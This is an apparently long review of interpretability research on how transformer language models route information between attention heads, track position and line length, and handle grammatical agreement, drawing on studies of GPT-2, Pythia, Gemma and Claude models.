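Merullo and colleagues looked for the directions that the S-inhibition heads use to send their signal. They started from a measure that Elhage and colleagues had proposed, which compares the matrix $W_1$ with which one head writes to the matrix $W_2$ with which a later head reads:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert}.$$

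A high score means that the later head reads from the directions the earlier head writes to. In GPT-2 small, pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then used a singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. One piece of inhibition head 8.6, when paired with the QK circuit of name mover 9.9, scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. The other inhibition heads also had one or two pieces that stood out.

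The measure of these pieces' effect was the name mover's attention to *Mary* minus its attention to the first *John*. Deleting the best-matching piece from a single inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, although head 7.3 was an exception. Keeping only that piece in every inhibition head left a difference of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping only the piece with which each head writes most strongly left a difference of 0.04. The strongest part of a head's output is thus almost useless for this task, and a token list that mainly reflects that part would miss the part that affects the name mover's attention.

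One of these directions controls which name the name mover avoids. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along this direction, scaled by different amounts. At one end of the scale, the name mover avoided the name that came first in the sentence, and at the other end it avoided the second. This worked regardless of the names, even though the vector came from the weights and contained nothing from the text.

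A change in attention doesn't guarantee a change in the answer, so they also swapped these signals between closely matched prompts. The swaps removed 97.5 per cent of the average preference for the right name and reversed the model's choice in 35 per cent of cases. For a direction that other researchers had optimised directly for this task, the corresponding figures were 111.5 and 45.1 per cent. The channel carries most of the signal, but the swap often leaves the model with little preference between the two names.

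The same channel helps GPT-2 small with longer lists. In one test, the prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Using three inhibition directions instead of one, Merullo and colleagues could make the name mover attend to objects by their place in the list. Each object had its own region of this three-dimensional space, but the regions became small and fragmented at about nine or ten objects. Setting the three values to suit the correct object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51 per cent, which the unaltered model reached with four. The researchers needed to know the answer to choose the values, so this shows what the channel can do but isn't a practical way to improve the model.

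They found no comparable channel from a previous-token head to the keys of an induction head. This may be because an induction head has to match any of thousands of tokens, while one dimension is enough to distinguish the first name from the second.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) also identifies features that carry information between heads in the two-name task, and uses them to trace redundant paths through GPT-2. The Merullo method is harder to apply to newer models because most of them encode position by rotating queries and keys, so no single QK matrix applies at every distance.

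### Attention sinks

Softmax attention weights always sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when the text contains nothing useful for it. Many heads then attend to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied did this whenever the current token hadn't appeared before.

If a head gives a share $a$ of its attention to the first token, its output is

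$$o_i = a\,W_{OV}\,x_1 + (1-a)\sum_{j>1} B_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,$$

where the weights $B_{ij}$ divide the rest of the attention among the other tokens and sum to one. When every text begins with the same special token, $x_1$ is always the same, because nothing comes before it. If $W_{OV}\,x_1$ is also short, attending to the first token effectively turns the head off. Gurnee and colleagues found that at the median head in GPT-2 medium, the first token's output is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. With 90 per cent of its attention on the first token, such a head passes on a tenth of what it would otherwise copy, plus a constant vector about 5 per cent as long as a typical output.

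Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that push heads into this state. For each neuron and each later head they calculated

$$h_n = \hat v_n^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top}\, k_1,$$

where $\hat v_n$ is the neuron's output vector scaled to length one and $k_1$ is the head's key at the first token. This is the change in attention score $\delta^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_j$ with the neuron's output as $\delta$ and the first token as $j$. A positive value suggests that the neuron turns the head down, and a negative value that it turns the head up. The unembedding doesn't appear in the formula, so the neuron's token list plays no part in the search.

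The score leaves out the neuron's effect on the head's attention scores for all the other positions. If the neuron raised every attention score equally, the attention weights wouldn't change. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4, L4.3594, on head 0 of layer 5. They removed only the neuron's contribution to that head's input at the current position. Where the neuron had been active, this lowered the head's attention to the first token and increased the norm of the head's output. L4.3594 is therefore an attention-deactivation neuron, meaning that its activity turns down a head in the next layer. Its effect on the final prediction depends on what the head would otherwise have copied. The paper shows five more neurons that turn heads up or down but doesn't estimate how common such neurons are.

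These neurons affect attention through the query. The first token's key also has to attract attention, and *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) traces how this happens in Llama 2. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the MLP in layer 3 adds a very long vector at the first token. Nearly all of it lies in the 5 per cent of directions (256 of 5,120) that the unembedding stretches least. The vector stays at the first token until the last few layers replace it with a prediction.

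Cancedda suspected that models use such weak directions to keep track of long-range information without disturbing the next prediction. To test this, Cancedda swapped the weak components between texts at the same position, which leaves the first token unchanged because it is identical in every text. Including the weakest 5 per cent of directions made no special difference in this test. But when Cancedda removed components only at the first token, predictions improved greatly once the weakest 5 per cent were restored.

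As long as those directions stayed in place, the model could do without many others. Removing a quarter of the directions after layer 12, while keeping the strongest and the weakest, raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Filters that disturbed the sinks often made the model repeat itself, possibly because heads that can't turn off copy too much.

Cancedda concluded that the main function of the weak directions is to support sinks. More recent evidence suggests they also do something closer to what Cancedda first expected. Kuleshova and colleagues made swaps that stopped Qwen3-8B from copying repeated random tokens, even though the swaps did not alter the first token. Cancedda's test measured average loss on ordinary web text, where exact copying matters much less.

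### Reading the QK circuit as pairs of tokens

A token readout of a QK circuit has a row for each current token and a column for each earlier token:

$$W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_E .$$

This works for heads that compare the words themselves, such as the head Dar and colleagues found pairing place names in GPT-2 medium. But the table leaves out anything earlier layers added to the stream. For a name mover at the end of the example sentence, the relevant entries pair the current token, *to*, with *Mary* and with *John*. These entries are the same in every text, so they can't explain why the head attends to *Mary* in one sentence and *John* in another.

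The largest entries can also be misleading. Adding the same number to a whole row leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences within the row. A pair may therefore have a high value only because its whole row does. Elhage and colleagues noted that there is no clearly correct way to put rows on a common scale.

### Explaining attention scores with features

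Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replaced the tokens in this kind of readout with sparse-autoencoder features. They wrote the stream at each position as a sum of active features, a constant bias and a reconstruction error. The attention score then becomes

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} \alpha_a\,\beta_b\; u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_b \;+\; \text{terms with the bias or the error},$$

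where $u_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, and $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_b$ are the features' strengths at the query and key positions. Each term in the sum pairs one feature at the current position with one at the earlier position, and researchers can rank the pairs by size. They label the features by the texts that activate them, so a label can be "the last token was *Aunt*" or "correct answer", which no single-token list could express.

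Kamath and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a prompt that repeats *Aunt* after mentioning *Aunt Sally*. The relevant heads attended to *Sally* because of two kinds of match, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. They then weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at *Sally*, but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped answering *Sally* and gave generic names for aunts.

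The earlier step was also less mechanical than in the two-layer model. The heads that copied information from *Aunt* to *Sally* responded mainly to a first name following a title, such as *Aunt* or *Mr*. With *Aunt Mary Sue*, the expected match did appear between "Mary" at the current position and "token after *Mary*" at the earlier one, and the match between names of aunts contributed separately.

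On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the answer was *B*. A token readout of the heads that copy *B* could show the letter but not why the heads copied that letter. The feature pairs showed that these heads attend to positions where "correct answer" features are active, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Moving those features to another option changed the model's answer.

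Attention can also carry out a comparison. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku used two sets of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance and discordance heads. Concordance heads attend from the colour to *banana* when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the query switched the attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from *Yes* to *No*. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with the question. The same heads helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

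The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the competing positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores for those positions, but they have no automatic way to find which ones mattered. Because of reconstruction errors, the method could not show how the model recognised the correct multiple-choice option. When the researchers changed a few heads, others compensated, so the *Aunt Sally* experiment required interventions on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. Holding the other heads' attention patterns fixed reduced that number by more than half.

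In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) break the space that queries and keys share into small, interpretable groups of dimensions. In language models, they found groups for categories of meaning and for binding, which links items that belong together in a text. A head attends strongly when the query and key align within one of these groups.

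Kamath and colleagues name each head for its role on a particular prompt, but they don't expect that to be its only role on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents an interactive tool for studying what a single head does across the full range of text a model processes.

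## How do models keep track of position and length?

Attention heads need information about where words are as well as what they are. In GPT-2 small's two-name circuit, some heads pass on which name came first. Models also use position directly, for example to determine when a line of text is full. The evidence suggests that models often represent position and length in directions that don't correspond to number words, even though the vocabulary contains numbers.

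### How position enters the model

The attention score $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$ depends only on the two tokens' vectors, so a head gives the same pair of vectors the same score whether the tokens are two or 200 positions apart. Designers therefore have to supply position separately, and most models use one of two methods.

GPT-2 learns one vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's embedding:

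$$x_i^{0} = e_i + p_i ,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $p_i$ is the vector for that position. The position vector is part of the residual stream, so one can multiply it by the unembedding and get a list of tokens. The list shows which words $p_i$ would promote directly, but the model needs the vector so that later components can tell positions apart.

Most newer models use rotary encodings. Each head computes its query and key as usual, splits them into pairs of numbers, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a pair that turns by $\theta$ per token, the contribution to the attention score is

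$$(R_{i\theta}\,q)^{\top}(R_{j\theta}\,k) = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\!\big(\alpha + (i-j)\,\theta\big),$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $\alpha$ is the angle between the query and key before rotation. The two positions appear only as a difference, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are.

Suppose $\theta$ is 30 degrees, $\alpha$ is −60 degrees and both vectors have length one. The score is 1 for a token two places back, 0.87 for one or three places back, and −1 for eight places back. Among nearby tokens, the head therefore attends most to the one two places back. But the pair makes a full turn every 12 tokens, so a token 14 places back also scores 1. Models avoid this ambiguity by using many pairs that turn at different speeds.

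Rotary encoding adds no position vector to the residual stream, so there is none to project onto the vocabulary. Before the first layer, two occurrences of the same token have identical vectors, wherever they are in the text. Each attention head rotates only its queries and keys, which it uses only to calculate attention scores. It doesn't rotate the values it copies through the OV circuit.

Position information can still reach the residual stream through what heads copy. For example, a head that attends equally to every token so far gives the first token a tenth of its attention at position 10 and a hundredth at position 100. Whatever it copies from the first token gets weaker as the text goes on, and later neurons can use that to estimate position. This only requires that tokens attend backwards, so it could work even in a model with no position encoding.

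### Neurons that respond to position

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) looked for MLP neurons whose activity depends on position rather than on the text. They studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so it is easy to record whether each one is on or off.

The researchers ran the models on 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code. For each neuron they calculated the mutual information between its state and the position, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other:

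$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of positions, $f_p$ is how often the neuron is active at position $p$, and $f$ is how often it is active overall. If a neuron is equally active at every position, the result is zero. A neuron counted as positional if the result was above 0.05.

With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores 0.69. One that is active 60 per cent of the time in the first half and 40 per cent in the second scores 0.02 and fails the test. The test can also miss neurons that respond only to a very short range of positions. A neuron that fires only at the first ten positions scores just 0.03, although position completely determines its activity. Voita and colleagues first became interested in position because they noticed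 neurons that fire only at the first few tokens.

Some neurons switch on and off repeatedly through a text, at the same positions whatever the text is about. The second layer of the smallest model has ten such neurons. Their active ranges have similar shapes but start at different positions, and all ten neurons are needed to cover the full 2,048 positions. Other neurons are active only before or after a certain position.

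Position neurons that switch repeatedly are the most common type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, but larger models have none. The larger models rely on neurons with broader patterns, although they receive the same kind of position vectors as the smaller ones. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models depend less on absolute position. Position neurons appear in two stages, the first in roughly the first third of the layers and the second, with weaker patterns, in the rest. Voita and colleagues suggest that the early stage helps detect short phrases and the later one helps the model use longer contexts.

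One experiment compared two 125-million-parameter models, one trained with position vectors and one without, to see whether position neurons depend on those vectors. Both models developed neurons with strong positional patterns, but neurons that switch on and off repeatedly appeared only in the model with position vectors, and only late in training.

Voita and colleagues report that the output vectors of strongly positional neurons don't seem to promote any meaningful set of words. They take this as evidence against the general view of MLP neurons as memories that match a pattern in the text and promote likely next words. However, they don't report how many of the token lists they examined or how they judged them, so this evidence is weaker than the systematic counts for GPT-2.

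Gurnee and colleagues later found position neurons in GPT-2 among the universal neurons, which recur in separately trained copies of the model, so training produces them fairly reliably. GPT-2's neurons rarely output exactly zero, so the finding doesn't depend on the exact zeros common in OPT. But both model families use learned position vectors, and these results don't show how common position neurons are in models with rotary encodings.

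### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Some text, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, has a fixed line width. To predict where each line ends, a model has to count characters, but its input consists of tokens, which have no visible length. It also has to infer the width from earlier lines.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of position and length. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku assigned high probability to the correct line breaks at every width.

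Ten sparse features in the early layers, found with a method related to sparse autoencoders, respond to the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. Usually two or three are active at once, and their relative strengths give a more precise count than any one range would.

They then averaged the residual stream after the early layers for each character count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation between them. Neighbouring counts have similar averages, and the count increases along the curve. GPT-2's learned position vectors form a similar spiral.

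A linear formula can predict the character count from the residual stream very accurately ($R^2 = 0.985$), but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction. Storing it that way would make it hard to compare with the line width, because an attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them. If the count and the line width were each a single number, the score for 42 characters in a 50-character line would be proportional to 42 × 50, or 2,100. In a 100-character line it would be 4,200, even though that line is less than half full.

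On a circle, the same multiplication can measure the difference. Suppose that a count $c$ has the vector $(\cos \omega c, \sin \omega c)$ and a line width $w$ has $(\cos \omega w, \sin \omega w)$. If a head rotates the count forward by $\Delta$ characters before comparing the two, the score is

$$\cos\!\big(\omega\,(w - c - \Delta)\big),$$

which is highest when exactly $\Delta$ characters remain. This is the same principle as a rotary encoding, but the count is in the residual stream and the head's QK weights do the rotating.

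With $\omega$ at 2 degrees per character and $\Delta = 5$, a count of 42 in a 50-character line scores 0.99. A count of 20 still scores 0.64, so the peak is broad. Adding two more circles that turn two and three times as fast makes it narrower. The three circles together take up six dimensions, and their average score is 0.97 for a count of 42 and −0.13 for a count of 20. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that a description of this kind captures nearly as much of the variation in Haiku's curve as the best possible one with the same number of dimensions, although the curve isn't exactly a set of circles.

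### One line, step by step

One of their examples has an intended width of 50 characters. The first line is 49 characters long, the second is 47, and the third so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be *aluminum*, but adding it and the space before it would make the line 51 characters long, so the model should start a new line. In a second version of the prompt, the element is *tin*, which fits.

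Haiku has to infer the maximum line width. One line ended at 49 characters, just before *the*, which would have brought it to 53, so the maximum is at least 49 and less than 53. For the *aluminum* version, Haiku gives the line break a probability of 0.79.

The count starts in the first layer. Token embeddings contain information about how many characters each token has, and several attention heads use it to estimate the length of the line. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends to the last line break and writes an estimate of around 16 characters, since tokens average about four characters each. Further into the line, it attends to recent tokens instead and writes a larger estimate, which it corrects if those tokens are longer or shorter than average.

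Other heads do the same over different ranges. Each head's output in this layer lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. The five most important heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads over the first two layers reach 0.97. A token list for any one head would therefore describe only part of the count, even if the vocabulary could express it.

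Haiku stores the width of earlier lines at the line-break tokens, in a second family of features similar to those for the count. Other attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare this width with the current line's count. At *called*, a boundary head forms a query from the count of 42, and at an earlier line break it forms a key from the width. Its QK circuit rotates the count and width curves so that each count matches a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full.

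Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues checked this by comparing the directions for counts and widths before and after applying the boundary head's QK weights. In the residual stream, the highest cosine similarity was about 0.25, between counts and equal widths. After applying the weights, it was close to 1, between counts and slightly larger widths. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

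A single boundary head can't determine how many characters remain on a line. In the example with circles, a head with $\Delta = 5$ gives the same score whether two or eight characters remain, because both are three away from its peak. One of Haiku's boundary heads can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, whose combined outputs give a distinct estimate for each distance from the end of the line.

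Here 8 characters remain, but *aluminum* with its space needs 9. Late in the network, the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the likely next word. It represents these two quantities in almost perpendicular directions, so their sum keeps both values. A flat boundary then separates words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a classifier built this way had an AUC of 0.91 for predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

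In the *aluminum* example, the most influential feature at this stage raises the score of the line break and lowers the score of *aluminum*. It receives input from a feature for saying *aluminum* and another for being close to the edge of the line. A vocabulary readout can show this last step. Some features of this kind have the line break as their top token and lower the scores of long words in general. But the readout would not show how the model counted the characters or compared the count with the line width.

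### Testing the mechanism

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues removed the dimensions containing it from one early layer. The loss rose substantially when the next token was a line break, but hardly changed otherwise.

They also changed the count at the last two tokens of the *aluminum* prompt. In three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed only the six dimensions of the curve. Replacing the later estimate of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

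Another test misled the model by inserting text that diverted the attention of its counting heads. Some of these heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but they also attend to `@@`, which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting `@@` into the *aluminum* prompt drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect were mostly code symbols. Strings that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to lower the probability of a line break more.

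This account doesn't explain how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles a next word that spans several tokens. The follow-up *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which covers models including Llama-3.1-8B, reports a result that conflicts with Anthropic's, so the details may not carry over to every model.

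Counting features are also hard to recognise from the texts that activate them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only by testing them on text with controlled line widths. One group recorded how much space was left when the previous line ended. This helps to predict the next word, because if a line ended with nine characters to spare, the next word was probably too long to fit. Haiku also has features for the row and column numbers of tables.

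### Does the model use the words for numbers?

Haiku's count could still produce number words in a readout if its directions lined up with those for number tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the Jacobian lens.

The model read short passages with a fixed line width. It then had to continue the passage, say how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number. For each task, the researchers recorded where two-digit numbers or number words appeared among the lens's top three tokens. They also repeated each run with a swap that exchanged the lens directions for 40–49 with those for 60–69 at every position. These are the results for one passage:

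| Task | Numbers in the lens's top three | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Wraps at about the right column | Wraps at the same column |
| Say the number of characters | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Across eleven passages, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Number tokens were essentially absent from the lens while the model wrapped text, but they appeared when it had to report or use the count. The swap reliably changed the answers to the two questions but not the line breaks.

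In the example, the swap changed 46 to 65, but an exact swap would have changed it to 66. The model's count may be slightly blurred. When the researchers asked the model to count silently while reading a 40-character line, the lens showed *forty* along with 39, 41 and 43.

These results show that Sonnet 4.5 can wrap text correctly when the lens shows no count. A researcher who looked only at those lists might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't keeping track of length. The two question tasks show that the lens can display the count when the model represents it in this form.

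The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than the missing numbers. If the directions for the forties are barely active, swapping them with those for the sixties changes little, so the wrapping should stay the same. The swap could also have missed an effect if the model used number-word directions for both the current count and a line width in the forties. Near the end of the line, the swap would then raise both by 20 and leave the number of remaining characters unchanged.

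In Haiku, the final decision depends on the number of characters remaining, which is small when the line is nearly full. The Sonnet test looked for the word *eight* but not the digit 8, and the swap affected neither. The test is therefore better evidence about the count and the width than about the difference between them.

The results also leave open the possibility that the model holds a number for the count in directions unlike those of number words, as Haiku's six-dimensional curve suggests. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues raise the same possibility about small numbers. They tested whether swapping one word's lens direction for another's would change the model's answers to several questions about the first word. Swaps worked best between countries and poorly between number words, which also had the weakest presence in the lens. This could mean that the model calculates with other directions.

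Depth is another possible explanation. Haiku builds its count in the first few layers and has features for the approaching end of the line about a third of the way through the network. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise over roughly the first third of the layers. If Sonnet works similarly, it could finish comparing the count with the line width before the lens becomes readable. Replacing the count in Sonnet's early layers, as the researchers did in Haiku, would show whether the count also determines where Sonnet breaks lines.

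## How is grammatical information used without being named?

A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with *are* has used the fact that *keys* is plural. To do so, it only has to score *are*, *were* and *have* above *is*, *was* and *has*, without raising the score of the word *plural*. A vocabulary readout can therefore show grammatical number either as the name of the property or as a group of words that fit it. The verb forms appear in readouts, but mainly near the end of the network. The name of a grammatical property may not appear at all unless the prompt includes a request for it.

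### From *keys* to *are*

The phrase *to the cabinet* makes the example harder, because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose *is*. Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) traced how Pythia-70M, a very small open model, handles such phrases. They ran it on pairs of texts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, estimated how much each sparse-autoencoder feature affects the choice of verb, and kept the features with the largest effects.

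Some of these features detect whether the subject noun is singular or plural. One position later, others detect that a phrase or clause describing the noun has begun. At the last word before the verb, attention brings in the noun's number from earlier positions, and features in later layers promote singular or plural verb forms. The model uses over 85 per cent of the same features for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars" and for relative clauses like "The athlete that the managers like". The relative-clause circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand has 86 parts and accounts for only 21 per cent of the model's performance, so it is a partial description of the process.

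Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, give a more complete account for Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0. In "The keys to the cabinet", the main route has three steps:

1. At *keys*, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 become active. One of them, 9.5060, has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns and −0.11 on singular nouns, about the same as on words that aren't nouns.
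2. At *cabinet*, where the model has to predict the verb, head 13.7 copies number information from *keys* and, to a lesser extent, from *to*.
3. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 respond to what the head has copied. Neuron 14.1160 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. It raises *are*, *were* and *have* and lowers *is*, *was* and *has*.

A clear list of verb forms appears at the third step, in the second-to-last layer. Yao and colleagues identified the ten neurons at *keys* by the words that activate them. A weight projection of these neurons could well favour plural verbs, since "The keys are" is a normal way to start a sentence, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the information again three words later. After *key*, the same neurons barely activate, so the singular has no strong output to project at this step.

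To activate the later neurons, the head's output has to line up with their input vectors. These can differ from the direction that separates *are* from *is* in the unembedding, so the output doesn't need to give a readable list of tokens either.

Yao and colleagues tested the route by replacing activations in one sentence with those from its counterpart, whose subject was plural instead of singular or vice versa. They measured the log-probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, averaged over 192 examples.

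| Part replaced | Average gap | Equivalent odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.48 | Correct form about 32 times as likely |
| Head 13.7 and 18 neurons | −2.29 | Wrong form about 10 times as likely |
| Head 13.7 alone | −1.25 | Wrong form about 3.5 times as likely |
| One direction in the head | −1.50 | Wrong form about 4.5 times as likely |
| The head's other 255 dimensions | 3.71 | Correct form about 41 times as likely |

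Almost everything the head contributes to this choice is in one of its 256 dimensions. But the researchers assembled the circuit partly by hand, and it leaves out the first MLP block, which may be where the model determines the noun's number. Replacing the circuit also normally moves the gap 83 per cent of the way to the other sentence's value, but only 42 per cent when an adverb follows *cabinet*.

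The route also changed during training. Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2 per cent of its training steps, at first using heads 15.7 and 15.2. Both are in the last layer, and a Pythia layer's MLP doesn't receive the output of that layer's heads, so these two heads could only affect the logits directly. Later, most of the effect came from head 13.7, which can also act through the neurons that follow it. The model was about as accurate as before, but a projection of this head left out part of its effect. The shift to an earlier layer isn't a general trend. Among ten copies of Pythia-410M, the leading head moved to an earlier layer in three and to a later one in two.

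### Which grammatical lists are readable

Neuron 14.1160 is evidence that grammar sometimes appears in token lists. Google's Gemma 2B has a similar neuron. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that one head in layer 13 writes the subject's number along a single direction, and that neuron 2069 in the same layer's MLP responds to it.

This neuron has two lists of top tokens because Gemma's gated MLPs allow strongly negative activations, which reverse the neuron's effect. When its activation is positive, the top tokens are forms such as *are*, *were* and *weren*. When it is negative, they include the singular verbs *is*, *has* and *was*, but also *gardent*, *sembrano* and *continúan*, which are plural verbs in French, Italian and Spanish. A reader who knew only English would probably not notice that the second list mixes singular and plural.

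The direction works in both English and Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took it from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. This changed the predicted verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse, while the other top predictions stayed mostly the same. A list of English verb forms would therefore describe only part of what the direction does. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the same intervention completely reversed the verb preference only for plural subjects.

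As with GPT-2's suppression neurons, a readable list can give the wrong idea of when a neuron is active. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found five neurons that oppose the correct verb form. Four are active after plural subjects but push towards singular verbs. Removing all five widened the gap in favour of the correct form by about 25 per cent.

Readers may also miss grammatical patterns. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from the texts that activate them and the tokens they affect most. Features from the agreement circuit scored 62 out of 100, and neurons scored 30. However, the raters often described a feature by topic, such as politics, and overlooked a syntactic description such as "plural nouns". Some lists that people call incoherent may therefore have a grammatical pattern that they missed.

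Other readable cases include the heads that Elhelo and Geva matched to relations such as that between a verb and its past tense, and the GPT-2 neuron whose list contains *which*, *whose* and *whom*. Partition neurons can also separate large classes of word forms. All these lists concern form or class, which differ from word to word in the vocabulary. No such group of words corresponds to the start of a clause, or to a noun's being the subject of a particular verb.

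### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Well before the current work on circuits, researchers found attention heads that track such relations. In 2019, Kevin Clark and co-authors described heads in BERT, an early Google language model, whose attention closely follows grammatical dependencies, and Elena Voita and co-authors found similar heads in translation models. Gurnee and colleagues later listed syntax neurons among the universal neurons in GPT-2.

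As with GPT-2's name movers, a table of token pairs can't show which grammatical relation a dependency head follows, because the entry for *is* and *window* is the same whether or not *window* is the subject. Researchers therefore identify these heads by where they attend. In GPT-2 small, four heads attend from verbs to their subjects at least 10 per cent more often than a rule based on typical word positions would predict.

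Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether the model depends on these four heads. They used 48 sentences such as "The woman by the window is", followed by a word that suits only one of the nouns, here *amused* for *woman* or *dusty* for *window*. They scored the model's preference between the two words on a scale where 1 matches its preference in a sentence with only *woman* and 0 matches its preference in a sentence with only *window*. The unaltered model averaged 0.94. Forcing all four heads to attend only to *window* lowered the score to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated *woman* as the subject.

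They also compared the four heads with random sets of four others. When they measured the effect on pairs of words like *amused* and *dusty*, the random heads had the larger effect in 12 per cent of simulations, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. It was significant for the whole next-word distribution, where the random heads had the larger effect in 3.5 per cent. The verb is already present in these sentences, so the test concerns how the model interprets the subject, not how it chooses between *is* and *are*.

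Results on verb agreement are also less clear in GPT-2 than in Pythia-1b, where replacing the output of head 13.7 with its average removes 67 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes some heads that attend strongly from the verb to the subject and others that attend broadly to all earlier words, but presents this analysis as inconclusive. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found no single circuit whose removal substantially harmed agreement, possibly because several circuits compute the subject's number independently.

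The same 2023 paper found that, in GPT-2 small, the circuit for a subject's number barely overlaps with the circuit for the number of the noun that a pronoun refers to. Even if both produced the token *plural* in a readout, that token wouldn't distinguish them. Detailed evidence of this kind covers only a small part of grammar, mostly how present and past forms of *be*, *have* and *do* agree with a subject in English and, to some extent, in Spanish.

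### When the name appears

The work on circuits leaves open whether a model ever represents grammatical terms such as *adjective* while it reads. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the same passage after being asked either for the next word or for a property of the text, such as its tense or the part of speech that should come next. The researchers checked the Jacobian lens at every token of the passage for the property's name.

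In one example, the next word in the passage should be an adjective. When asked for that word, the model answered *unacceptable*, but neither *adjective* nor *adj* appeared among the lens's top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When asked for the word's part of speech, the model answered correctly, and adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. In another example, the model continued the passage in the past tense when asked for the next word, but *past* appeared only when it was asked when the events took place.

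The passage is identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the question. A question about parts of speech may itself activate grammatical terms in the model, but that doesn't explain how the model produced an adjective without them. It must have represented the requirement in some other form, perhaps as a bias toward words of the right class. These examples only compare readouts, so they don't test whether the model uses a grammatical term when one appears.

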